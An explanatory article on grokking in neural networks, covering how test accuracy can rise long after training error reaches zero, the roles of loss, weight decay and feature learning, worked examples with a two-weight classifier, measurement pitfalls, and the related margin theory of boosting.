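# Generalisation after training error reaches zero: how a model's answers can improve as its internal computation changes

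## Training error, training loss and the first reports of grokking

Grokking sometimes occurs when people train neural networks. A network learns to answer its training examples correctly but keeps failing on new ones for a long time, then gets those right too after much more training on the same examples. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the name in *Grokking* (2022), a short paper from the AI company OpenAI. They took it from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean "understand completely". The definition has hardly changed since. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) still describes a network that fits its training set first, stays near chance on other examples, and generalises only with longer training.

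During the long middle stretch of training, the network already answers every training question correctly, but further training on those questions changes its answers to other questions. This is puzzling because the network seems to have nothing left to learn from the training questions.

### Training, testing and the loss

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces a score for each possible answer. These scores are called logits, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The numbers the network multiplies by are called weights, and training adjusts them.

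Researchers split their examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the network, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well the network does on inputs it has not trained on. Many papers call the test set the validation set. Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. A network generalises if it also does well on the test set. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls the difference between the results on the two sets the generalisation gap.

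A network can answer every training example correctly from memory alone. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* compares a student who has memorised old exam answers with one who is good at spotting patterns. The first does better if the old questions come up again, but may freeze if they don't. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels of a set of images with random ones, which removed any connection between image and label. Standard networks still reached zero training error, with test results no better than chance, and training took only a little longer than it did on the true labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) adds that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. Correct training answers therefore don't show what a network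 computes on other inputs. It may have a memorising mechanism, a set of internal steps that works only for the examples it trained on, or a generalising mechanism, whose steps also work on new inputs.

Training lowers the error indirectly, by lowering a smooth substitute called the loss. The error is a count, and a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change it, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust them. For questions with a fixed list of answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy. To compute it, the softmax function first turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability.

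Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through an example with three possible answers, cat, chicken and dog, and logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the picture shows a chicken, the network has classified it correctly, and if it also classifies every other training example correctly, its training error is zero. But the loss on this example is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, so training can still reduce it.

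It lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For cross-entropy the gradient at the logits has a very simple form, the predicted probabilities minus the ideal ones:

(0.21, 0.69, 0.10) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.21, −0.31, 0.10)

The next step therefore raises the chicken score and lowers the other two, although the answer was already right. The change would be zero only if the chicken's probability were exactly 1, which finite logits can't produce.

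Extra training can lower the loss without changing any of a network's answers. On this example, it increases the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one. The margin here is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. Doubling all three logits raises the margin to 2.4 and the chicken's probability to 0.90, and lowers the loss to 0.11, but the answer stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning makes the same point about a whole training set: once a simple linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights drives the training loss towards zero without moving the boundary between one answer and another.

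Squared error, the other common loss, compares the outputs with a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, and adds up the squared differences. Outputs of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, with the middle answer correct, give a loss of 0.14, so here too the training error can be zero while the loss is not. But with squared error, a network can reach a loss of exactly zero by matching its targets, and overshooting them increases the loss. Doubling those three outputs would raise it to 0.36.

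A second force often acts on the weights during training. Weight decay pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. In the form that Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* gives for plain gradient descent, the update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · (gradient of the loss),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the decay. The first term does not depend on the data. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the settings Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, each step shrinks every weight by a tenth of one per cent, and a weight that the gradient did nothing to sustain would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. Once the training answers are right, then, two things can still move the weights: what remains of the gradient, and the decay if there is any.

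### Filling in a table

The first reports of grokking concern modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 11 + 2 makes 1. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, the addition table looks like this, with five entries missing:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
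| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

The twenty visible entries are the training set and the five blanks are the test set. A network can store the twenty answers one by one, which gives it no basis for filling the blanks, or it can find the rule and fill them all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, notes that the table for a clock with p hours has p² entries, while a single operation accounts for all of them.

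The task is harder for a network than for a reader because Power and colleagues gave the network each number as a bare symbol with no internal structure. Nothing in the input showed that 3 comes after 2, or that the symbols were numbers at all. In effect, the network receives the same grid with each number replaced by an arbitrary letter. It therefore cannot distinguish multiplication on a clock with a prime number of hours p, leaving out zero, from addition on a clock with p − 1 hours, because the two are the same puzzle with the symbols renamed. On the five-hour clock, for example, the powers of 2 with exponents 0 to 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 2 × 4 = 3 corresponds to adding the exponents, 1 + 2 = 3.

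Such tables are useful for studying generalisation because they are finite, so a researcher can test a network on every blank, whereas a test set of photographs is only a sample of the possible images.

### The run of a million steps

Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* reports that the OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident. A team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network, which had been failing on unseen sums, became accurate on them. An early version of the paper, *Grokking* by Power, Burda and colleagues (2021), appeared at a workshop on mathematical reasoning the year before the version that most later work cites.

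Many practitioners stop training when the validation error has not improved for some number of passes through the data. This practice, called early stopping, would have hidden grokking.

The best-known result in the 2022 paper concerns division on a clock with 97 hours. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. On the five-hour clock, 3 / 2 = 4, because 4 × 2 = 8, which is 3 on that clock. With zero excluded as a divisor, the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Power and colleagues put a random half of them in the training set. The network was a small transformer, the design also used in large language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the symbols. It read each equation as a string of symbols, and the loss was calculated only on the answer.

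Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000, and took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level, about a thousand times as long. With the paper's usual batches of 512 equations, a million steps is roughly 110,000 passes through the training half of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the time validation accuracy takes to reach this level to the time training accuracy takes.

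The late rise in test accuracy, from near chance to near perfect, took about nine tenths of the run's training steps. It looks sudden on a graph with a logarithmic time axis, and people often describe it that way.

The loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began to fall. Accuracy was already near chance and could hardly get worse, but the loss could still rise. A network that gives 97 answers equal probability has a cross-entropy of about 4.6. If it becomes confident in a wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of one in ten thousand, its loss is 9.2. For most of the delay, then, the network was probably becoming more confident in wrong answers. Anyone judging the run by its held-out loss at step 50,000 would have concluded that training was doing harm. Power and colleagues thought this second fall in the loss might be distinct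 from double descent, a known pattern in which test loss falls, rises and falls again, because it came so long after the training loss had become very small and because accuracy never dipped.

In this run, Power and colleagues trained the network with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They used no weight decay, as they note in the appendix, because they wanted to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay added. The most famous example of grokking therefore happened without weight decay, which is central to many later explanations.

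### Less data, more steps

Large delays were typical of every kind of table in the study, but only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the allotted steps. With more of the table to train on, the training and validation curves tended to rise together, with little delay. The same network may therefore grok an operation or learn it in the ordinary way, depending on how many of the table's entries are left blank.

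Power and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affected the time to generalise on S5, the group of all the ways to reorder five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, and carrying out one after another always gives a third, so the table has 14,400 entries. They gave each run up to 500,000 steps and took the median over seven random starts. When the training set covered around 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data, about 144 entries, lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, five such cuts in a row would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and fell slightly as the set got smaller, so the difficulty of fitting the training set does not explain the length of the delay.

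Within a range of dataset sizes, a network trained on less data eventually performed just as well, rather than worse as would usually be expected, but it took far longer to do so.

### What helped, and what never worked

On the same S5 table, Power and colleagues compared about ten ways of training, each with a budget of 100,000 steps. Weight decay was especially effective, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other interventions. To test whether part of the benefit came simply from small weights suiting small tasks, they pulled the weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero. This also helped, but less, which suggests that a preference for small weights explains some but not all of the effect. Noise in the training steps helped too, and the learning rate had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten.

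Later work suggests that weight decay is even more important. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition with a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the table and weight decay of 1. The network fitted its training set quickly and generalised after around 10,000 steps, by a method that treats addition as rotation around a circle. They saw no grokking without any regularisation, the general term for measures such as weight decay that restrain a network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) calls weight decay the dominant factor and reports that its useful range is narrow.

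*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) gives the clearest figures for how weight decay affects the delay before generalisation, using networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together. The networks generalised on addition after about 13,000 steps with a decay strength of 1.0, and after about 98,000 with a strength of 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the decay strength multiplied by the delay in steps stayed at roughly 8,000 to 10,000, which suggests that weight decay sets the pace of generalisation in this range. With no decay, the networks never generalised.

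That is hard to reconcile with the division run, which generalised without weight decay. The difference may be partly due to the length of training. The longest training budget that *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* mentions is 250,000 steps, and Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted 40,000, compared with a million for the division run. A network that would have generalised very late could therefore have been counted as one that never did. The tasks and the amounts of data also differ. Instabilities in optimisers such as Adam may also have some of the same effects as weight decay, a possibility that Nanda and colleagues credit to Thilak and colleagues (2022). In any case, the division run shows that weight decay is not always what drives a late gain.

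On some tables, the network did not generalise within its training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it learned only the training answers, even when the training set held 95% of the table. Power and colleagues remark that the data is effectively random to such a model. Training long after training error reaches zero is evidently not always enough to produce generalisation.

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi and colleagues (2024) conjectured that a network can learn an operation when it has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), which means transforming each input separately, adding the results in modular arithmetic, and transforming the sum. Multiplication has this form, since logarithms turn it into addition, but x³ + xy² + y does not. They trained networks simpler than transformers and found a clear difference between operations that have this form and those that don't. *Towards Empirical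 Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that transformers grok polynomials easily when these factor through a + b or a − b.

The conjecture cannot be the exact boundary for transformers, because Power and colleagues had already seen them generalise on an operation that breaks it, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. Doshi and colleagues also wrote weights by hand for a network that computes the supposedly unlearnable polynomials, by joining parts that multiply to a part that adds. Such networks therefore exist, but ordinary training of standard networks does not produce them.

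### What was still changing

Power and colleagues found one early clue about the inside of the network by swapping the answers of some training equations, so that the data contained errors no rule could predict. The network still reached 100% training accuracy, errors included, and up to 1,000 errors made little difference to how well it generalised. It evidently had ample capacity to memorise, so a lack of capacity cannot be what made it learn the rule. *Quanta Magazine* describes a later experiment at the University of Maryland in which a network first memorised some wrong answers in its training data, then gave the correct answers to those questions after grokking.

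Power and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They trained networks on S5 until about half had generalised, and found that less sharp networks tended to have higher validation accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.80). They took this as a hint that grokking may need a flat region of the loss. Because they compared the networks at only one moment, the result cannot show whether flatness caused the generalisation or only accompanied it.

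Power and colleagues' most suggestive results were pictures of the output weights of networks that had generalised, projected into two dimensions. For modular addition, the numbers lay in a ring, in the order produced by repeatedly adding 8. For S5, the reorderings fell into clusters that match subdivisions known from group theory. Nobody had given the networks this structure, and it was clearer in those trained with weight decay. But the pictures show only finished networks, so they do not show when the ring formed or whether the network uses it to produce answers. The ring could have formed early, while a memorising mechanism still determined the answers, or only as validation accuracy began to rise. The accuracy curves do not distinguish these cases or show what was still changing in the network once its training answers were right.

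## What a late gain in test accuracy implies about the computation

Suppose a network answers a test question wrongly after 1,000 training steps and answers the same question correctly after a million. If evaluation is deterministic, meaning that the same weights always give the same answer to the same input, the network now computes a different function. Its architecture hasn't changed, so its weights must be different. The input is also the same, so at least some of the numbers the network computes to produce its answer must differ too.

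In the division run, validation accuracy rose from 1% to 99%, so the network must have changed its answers to at least 98% of the held-out equations, or about 4,560 of 4,656.

A late gain in test accuracy shows only that the model's computation changed, not how it changed. A fall in accuracy would support the same conclusion, and this also happens. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalised and then, after about ten million steps without weight decay, stopped generalising, although the training data had stayed the same.

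A late rise in test accuracy doesn't establish that a network first memorised its training answers and then replaced them with a general algorithm, although people often conclude this and it may be true of a particular network. The general algorithm might have formed long before the rise, or both mechanisms might still be there at the end. The network may also have had only one set of features throughout, whose proportions shifted. Even very simple models can generalise late. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports this for linear regression, and *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it can happen in linear regression with weight decay.

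A delay in generalisation is not by itself evidence of a new kind of solution. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that, on the two tasks it examines, networks that generalised late ended up with the same features as networks that learned steadily.

(A network can also give better answers by computing for longer with fixed weights, for example by producing several answers and choosing among them, but that is a different way of improving.)

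### A classifier with two weights

A very small example shows why the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. A classifier receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The classifier answers "plus" if the score is positive and "minus" if it is negative. The score represents the "plus" logit minus the "minus" logit, so its absolute value is the margin on a correctly answered example. The classifier's only features are the two inputs, and training can change only the weights w₁ and w₂.

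The training set has two examples, (1, 1), labelled plus, and (−1, −1), labelled minus. The two features have the same sign in each example, so either one is enough to classify both correctly. The features have opposite signs in the two test points, (1, −1) and (1, −0.5), which are both labelled plus.

Training starts from the weights (1, 3), which already give zero training error. The classifier gets both test points wrong because it gives x₂ too much weight. The table shows how three changes affect it. The loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the two training examples.

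| Weights | Score on (1, 1) | Training loss | Weight norm | Score on (1, −1) | Score on (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), the start | 4 | 0.018 | 3.2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (10, 30), ten times larger | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 31.6 | −20 | −5 |
| (3, 1), swapped | 4 | 0.018 | 3.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (3, 5), 2 added to each | 8 | 0.0003 | 5.8 | −2 | 0.5 |

Multiplying both weights by ten lowers the training loss without changing any answer, as doubling the logits did in the chicken example. On (1, −1), where the classifier is wrong, the loss rises from 2.1 to 20.

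In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on modular arithmetic and other tasks that produce grokking. They found that once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates mostly pointed in a direction that scales up the logits.

This scaling can stop learning. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format, adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1. When the margin passes about 17, the wrong answer's contribution to the softmax sum is that small. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer. The classifier with weights (10, 30) and a margin of 40 would be well past that point.

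Swapping the weights from (1, 3) to (3, 1) leaves both training scores, the training loss and the weight norm unchanged, but the model now gets both test points right. Someone who recorded only those quantities and test accuracy would see only test accuracy change.

**Following the gradient.** Gradient descent would do neither of these things here. To raise the score on (1, 1), it adds equal amounts to both weights. To lower the score on (−1, −1), it does the same. After it has added a total of t to each weight, the weights are (1 + t, 3 + t) and the score on (1, −0.5) is

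(1 + t) − 0.5(3 + t) = −0.5 + 0.5t,

which becomes positive once t exceeds 1. The classifier has acquired no new feature. It gets this test point right whenever w₂ is less than twice w₁, and adding the same amount to both weights brings their ratio down from 3 towards 1. The ratio never falls below 1, which is what (1, −1) would need, so the score there stays at −2 however long training lasts.

The correction is also slow, because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. With a learning rate of 0.1, t reaches 1 after about 1,750 steps, although the training error was zero from the start. For a test point at (1, −0.9), t would have to reach 17, which would take more than 10¹⁷ steps even with perfect arithmetic.

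Scaling up and following the gradient are both examples of further fitting, in which the model uses features it already has to keep lowering the training loss after training error reaches zero. Further fitting may therefore change no test answers, or correct some of them after a long delay.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a larger model of the same kind. One input, the core feature, always matches the label but is very small. Hundreds of others, the nuisance features, are random numbers with no real connection to the label, though in a finite training set some of them line up with it by chance. The model quickly reaches high training accuracy by using these coincidences, while its weight on the core feature grows slowly. Its test accuracy is

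Φ(θ / ‖w‖),

where θ is the core feature's contribution to the score, ‖w‖ is the norm of the nuisance weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the two are equal, test accuracy is 84%, and it reaches 95% when θ is 1.64 times as large. Multiplying both by ten would change nothing.

Gning and Dohmatob proved that this model can generalise late without weight decay when there are more training examples than nuisance features. In that case, the nuisance features alone cannot fit the labels exactly, so the model eventually starts using the core feature as the training loss falls. The core feature was available all along, so this late gain also comes from further fitting. Weight decay could prevent the gain. In one simulation with 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and a core feature of size 0.01, a decay strength of 0.001 kept the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy.

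### What drove the change, and what changed

Weight decay can correct the same test point that the gradient corrected. Any pair of weights in the two-feature classifier can be written as

a(1, 1) + b(−1, 1),

and the starting weights (1, 3) have a = 2 and b = 1. The training scores are 2a and −2a, so they don't depend on b, and the gradient of the training loss never changes b.

Weight decay shrinks both a and b. At a strength of about 0.009, its pull on a initially cancels the push from the training loss, and the training scores stay at 4 and −4. Nothing opposes its pull on b, so b keeps shrinking. The score on (1, −0.5) is 1 − 1.5b, which becomes positive when b falls below two thirds. With a learning rate of 0.1 this takes about 450 steps, and the training loss stays flat throughout.

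The cause of a late gain in test accuracy is therefore a separate question from what changed in the model. The cause may be the falling training loss, weight decay, or something else, such as noise in the training steps. The change may be in the scale of the outputs, the balance among existing features, or the features themselves. In this example, the gradient and weight decay both corrected (1, −0.5) by changing the balance, so different causes produced the same kind of change.

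Neither would correct (1, −1). Its score is −2b, which weight decay brings closer to zero but never makes positive. The training data therefore allow the swap to (3, 1), but ordinary training would not produce it. Decay applied only to w₂ would eventually correct (1, −1).

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out the general version of this argument for models whose outputs are linear in their weights, trained with squared error. Some directions of movement in the weights change the training predictions. Others leave every training prediction alone but change predictions on new inputs, and Kim calls these the grokking subspace. The rest change no predictions at all. In the two-feature classifier, b measures movement in the grokking subspace. Weight decay is the only force that shrinks this part of the weights, and the number of steps it needs is roughly proportional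 to

(1 − β) / (ηλ),

where η and λ are the learning rate and decay strength, as before, and β is the momentum, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next. With λ = 0 the time is infinite, so this mechanism cannot explain the division run, which had no weight decay.

The two-feature classifier's features are its inputs, so they cannot change during training, but a network with hidden layers learns its own features. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gives examples of two-layer networks that generalise late without weight decay while their weight norm rises, and it attributes the delay to features that form late. The falling training loss drives this change too, but the change is not further fitting, because the network is learning new features.

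Early memorisation may be necessary for such features to form. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), the output layer must first fit the training data using the existing features, because the hidden layer doesn't receive a gradient it can use to build better ones until then.

In a deep network, each layer's features are built from weighted combinations of the previous layer's, so it isn't always clear whether a feature is new or the balance among existing features has shifted. Researchers have to choose where features end and the readout begins. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) counted the last layer as the readout and everything before it as features. They fitted a fresh readout, called a linear probe, to the network's features at various points in training, using only the training examples.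 If the probe does much better than the network on the test set, the network already has useful features but its own readout uses them poorly.

Chou and colleagues also measured how easily the features separate one answer from another. On modular addition and two other standard grokking tasks, this separability improved gradually. Depending on the task and architecture, 5 to 50% of its total improvement on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. This shows that the features changed, but it is evidence against a sudden change when test accuracy jumped.

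### Unchanged training answers

A network can keep giving the same training answers while changing how it computes them. When the weights change from (1, 3) to (3, 1), the score on the input (1, 1) stays at 4, but x₂ contributes 3 of the 4 before the change and x₁ contributes 3 after it.

Ablation can reveal the difference. Setting x₂ to zero reduces the score on (1, 1) from 4 to 1 with the original weights, but only from 4 to 3 after the swap. The answer is still "plus" in both cases, so the researcher would have to look at the scores. Replacing x₂ with its opposite is a harsher test. The score becomes −2 with the original weights and 2 after the swap, so the answers differ too. Nanda and colleagues apply the same idea to a real network with excluded loss, which is the training loss after removing the features that the general method uses.

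A network's weights can change in many ways without changing its outputs on the training set. Kim trained a two-layer network on addition with a 17-hour clock, using 158 of the 289 sums, and examined it after it had fitted the training set but before it generalised. The network had 6,528 weights and 2,686 training outputs, one for each possible answer to each training sum. That left 3,842 independent directions in which the weights could move slightly without, to a first approximation, changing any training output. Kim found that moving the weights in these directions could produce any small change in the network's 2,040 outputs for 120 unseen sums.

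This was one small network, and the calculation covers only small movements of its weights, which later moved a long way. Kim's theory, which treats the features as fixed, predicted to within about 25% how fast the test loss settled. But the part of the weights that the theory tracks shrank several times more slowly than the test loss did, which Kim takes as a sign that the features were also changing.

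### What each account predicts

The possible explanations of a late gain make different predictions. The table assumes cross-entropy loss. Its last column covers an experiment in which a researcher switches off weight decay as soon as the network has fitted its training set.

| What happened | Training loss | Training margins | Features | Ablations | If weight decay is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
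| The outputs only grew | Falls | Grow in proportion | Same | Each feature matters in the same proportion as before | No test answers change in either case |
| Further fitting shifted the balance | Falls | Grow | Same; a fresh readout could do well earlier | Importance moves between existing features | The gain still comes, perhaps at a different time |
| Weight decay shifted the balance | Roughly flat | Roughly flat | Same; a fresh readout could do well earlier | Importance moves between existing features | The gain disappears |
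| The training loss drove new features | Falls | Grow | New ones form | The answers come to depend on parts that did not matter before | The gain still comes |
| Weight decay drove new features | Roughly flat | Roughly flat | New ones form | The answers come to depend on parts that did not matter before | The gain disappears |

The loss and the margins can help show what drove a gain, but they look the same whether the balance shifted or new features formed. A researcher has to examine the network's internal computation to tell those two cases apart. The explanations can also be true together, as they probably were in Kim's network.

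A falling weight norm is a poor substitute for the experiment in the last column. Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function less prone to rounding errors, which made networks generalise late without weight decay, and the weight norm rose substantially as the networks generalised.

The experiment needs many runs, because a single run with weight decay and a single run without it could differ by luck. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing only the computer's floating-point arithmetic changed whether a run generalised in 16 to 19% of cases, while the overall proportion that generalised stayed about the same.

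The runs also have to be long enough for a late gain to appear. Ootani trained transformers of three sizes on addition with a ten-hour clock, with twelve runs for each setting. With a decay strength of 0.1, every run generalised within 15,000 passes through the data. With 0.01, ten of the twelve smallest networks did, but only one of the twelve largest did. Ootani suggests that the others would probably have generalised with more training, since Kim's formula implies that generalisation takes ten times as long with a tenth of the decay.

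### How measurement can mislead

Accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong, so a gradual change can look sudden. In the two-feature classifier, the score on (1, −0.5) rises smoothly as t increases, with no abrupt change inside the classifier when the score crosses zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a more extreme case in which the probability of the right answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question while accuracy stayed at zero, if one wrong answer remained slightly more probable.

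A late jump in test accuracy can depend on a threshold the researcher chose. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, counted a numerical prediction as correct if its squared error was below a fixed value. The training and test losses both fell smoothly but passed that value at different times, so test accuracy jumped late. They describe the jump as an artefact of the accuracy measure. The model's predictions had already been improving before it.

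The choice of test-accuracy threshold also affects how long the delay appears to be. Kim's network fitted its training set after about 400 steps, passed 50% test accuracy at about 7,000 and passed 90% at about 10,500. The delay is about 50% longer if measured to the 90% threshold instead of the 50% threshold.

Small test sets can also mislead, because the best of many scores may be high by chance. In some of Ootani's experiments, the network never saw three of the ten rows of the addition table, and those rows made up the whole test set of 30 sums. Nothing in the training data revealed their answers, so even an ideal learner could expect to get only 14% right. Four runs seemed to beat that limit by more than chance would allow when Ootani took each run's best score from about 150 evaluations, but none of the 144 runs in the study did when he used the final scores.

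A network with a 14% chance of getting each sum right will get ten or more of the 30 right about once in 170 evaluations. Over 150 independent evaluations, the chance that this happens at least once is nearly 60%. This estimate is rough because successive evaluations of one network are not fully independent, but the network's guesses do shift as its weights change, and choosing the best checkpoint selects the luckiest guesses. The network's answers have changed between checkpoints, so the weak conclusion still holds, but the network has learned nothing about the missing rows. To guard against this, Ootani counted a run as having generalised only if it scored at least 70% on two evaluations in a row.

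Measuring a network's internals at only one checkpoint can also mislead. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the numbers that represent each input symbol, which is roughly how many independent dimensions those numbers use. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank kept falling for more than 10,000 steps after test accuracy jumped. Two networks with slightly different limits on their weight norm had similar effective ranks at the jump, but after much longer training one had fallen from about 46 to 42 and the other from about 48 to 12.

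## Late gains without new features: linear models and boosting

In the 1990s, before grokking was reported, researchers saw late gains in test accuracy in boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers by weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) trained classifiers to recognise letters of the alphabet. A single decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of tests, misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost reached zero training error after combining five trees, with a test error of 8.4%. By the thousandth tree the test error had fallen to 3.1%, although there had been no training errors left to correct and the classifier had grown to more than two million nodes.

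AdaBoost gives every training example a weight, and all the weights are equal at first. On each round it trains a new tree on the weighted examples, then raises the weights of those the tree got wrong and lowers the others, so that the next tree concentrates on the hard cases. In the version for two classes, a tree with a weighted error of ε receives

½ log((1 − ε) / ε)

votes. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.1 votes, and AdaBoost triples the weights of the examples the tree got wrong and divides the others by three, before rescaling them all to sum to one. This continues after the combined vote is right on every training example, because the individual trees still make mistakes.

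Whether boosting adds new features depends on what counts as a feature. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that AdaBoost is equivalent to lowering the loss of a linear model by changing one weight at a time. That model has a feature for every tree the algorithm could build, and nearly all of the weights are zero. On this view, boosting is further fitting, because the features are fixed and the training loss keeps falling. If only the trees already in the vote count, each round adds a feature.

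### The margin explanation and the dispute over it

Schapire and colleagues attributed the late gain to larger margins. In boosting, an example's margin is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the largest share for any wrong answer. It lies between −1 and 1, and doubling the weight of every tree's vote doesn't change it. About 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100.

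They also proved a bound. With high probability, and for any threshold θ above zero, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term that grows roughly as

√(log n · log H / (n θ²)),

where n is the number of training examples and H is the number of possible trees. The number of trees in the vote doesn't appear. To see why, imagine drawing a small committee of trees at random, in proportion to their votes. If most margins are large, the committee will usually agree with the full vote. There are relatively few possible small committees, so a committee that does well on the training set is unlikely to have done so by chance. A vote of a thousand trees with large margins is therefore close to a much simpler rule.

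Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose to predict actual error rates. The statistician Leo Breiman soon challenged the explanation. He designed a boosting algorithm, arc-gv, that raises the smallest margin in the training set. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data. In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the comparison on five datasets, using 500 rounds and trees with exactly 16 leaves.

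| Dataset | Test error (%), AdaBoost | Test error (%), arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 | 7.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
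| Splice | 3.18 | 3.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's result held up on all five datasets. Reyzin and Schapire replied that arc-gv had built deeper trees, which are more prone to overfitting, so the comparison had not isolated the effect of the margins. This explanation fits the breast cancer data better than the digits 1 and 7, where the depths were almost the same and arc-gv still made nearly twice as many errors as AdaBoost. They then limited both algorithms to trees with a single test. Arc-gv's smallest margin was usually still larger than AdaBoost's, but its average margin was much lower (0.07 against 0.27 on the breast cancer data), and AdaBoost did slightly better on four of the five datasets. *Boosting the Margin* had based its argument on all the margins, not only the smallest. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) defends the explanation in a similar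 way, with a bound that includes the average margin and its variance.

A later experiment is harder to explain by margins. In *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, Martinez and Gray (2019) kept the trees of a trained ensemble and changed only the weight of each tree's vote, so that every training margin rose or stayed the same. Test performance didn't necessarily improve. Neither tree depth nor the shape of the margin distribution could explain this, because the trees were the same and no margin had fallen. Martinez and Gray conclude that the theory is insufficient, not that it is false.

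Growing margins often accompany a late gain but don't guarantee one. The same caution applies to a neural network whose margins grow during the delay.

### A slow turn towards the maximum margin

Gradient descent on a linear classifier also increases the margins, and here there is an exact result. Suppose that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, in which case the data are called linearly separable. Soudry and colleagues proved that with cross-entropy loss, no weight decay and a small enough learning rate, the weights after t steps are

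w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the two answers as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The weights grow forever, and their direction turns towards ŵ from any starting point.

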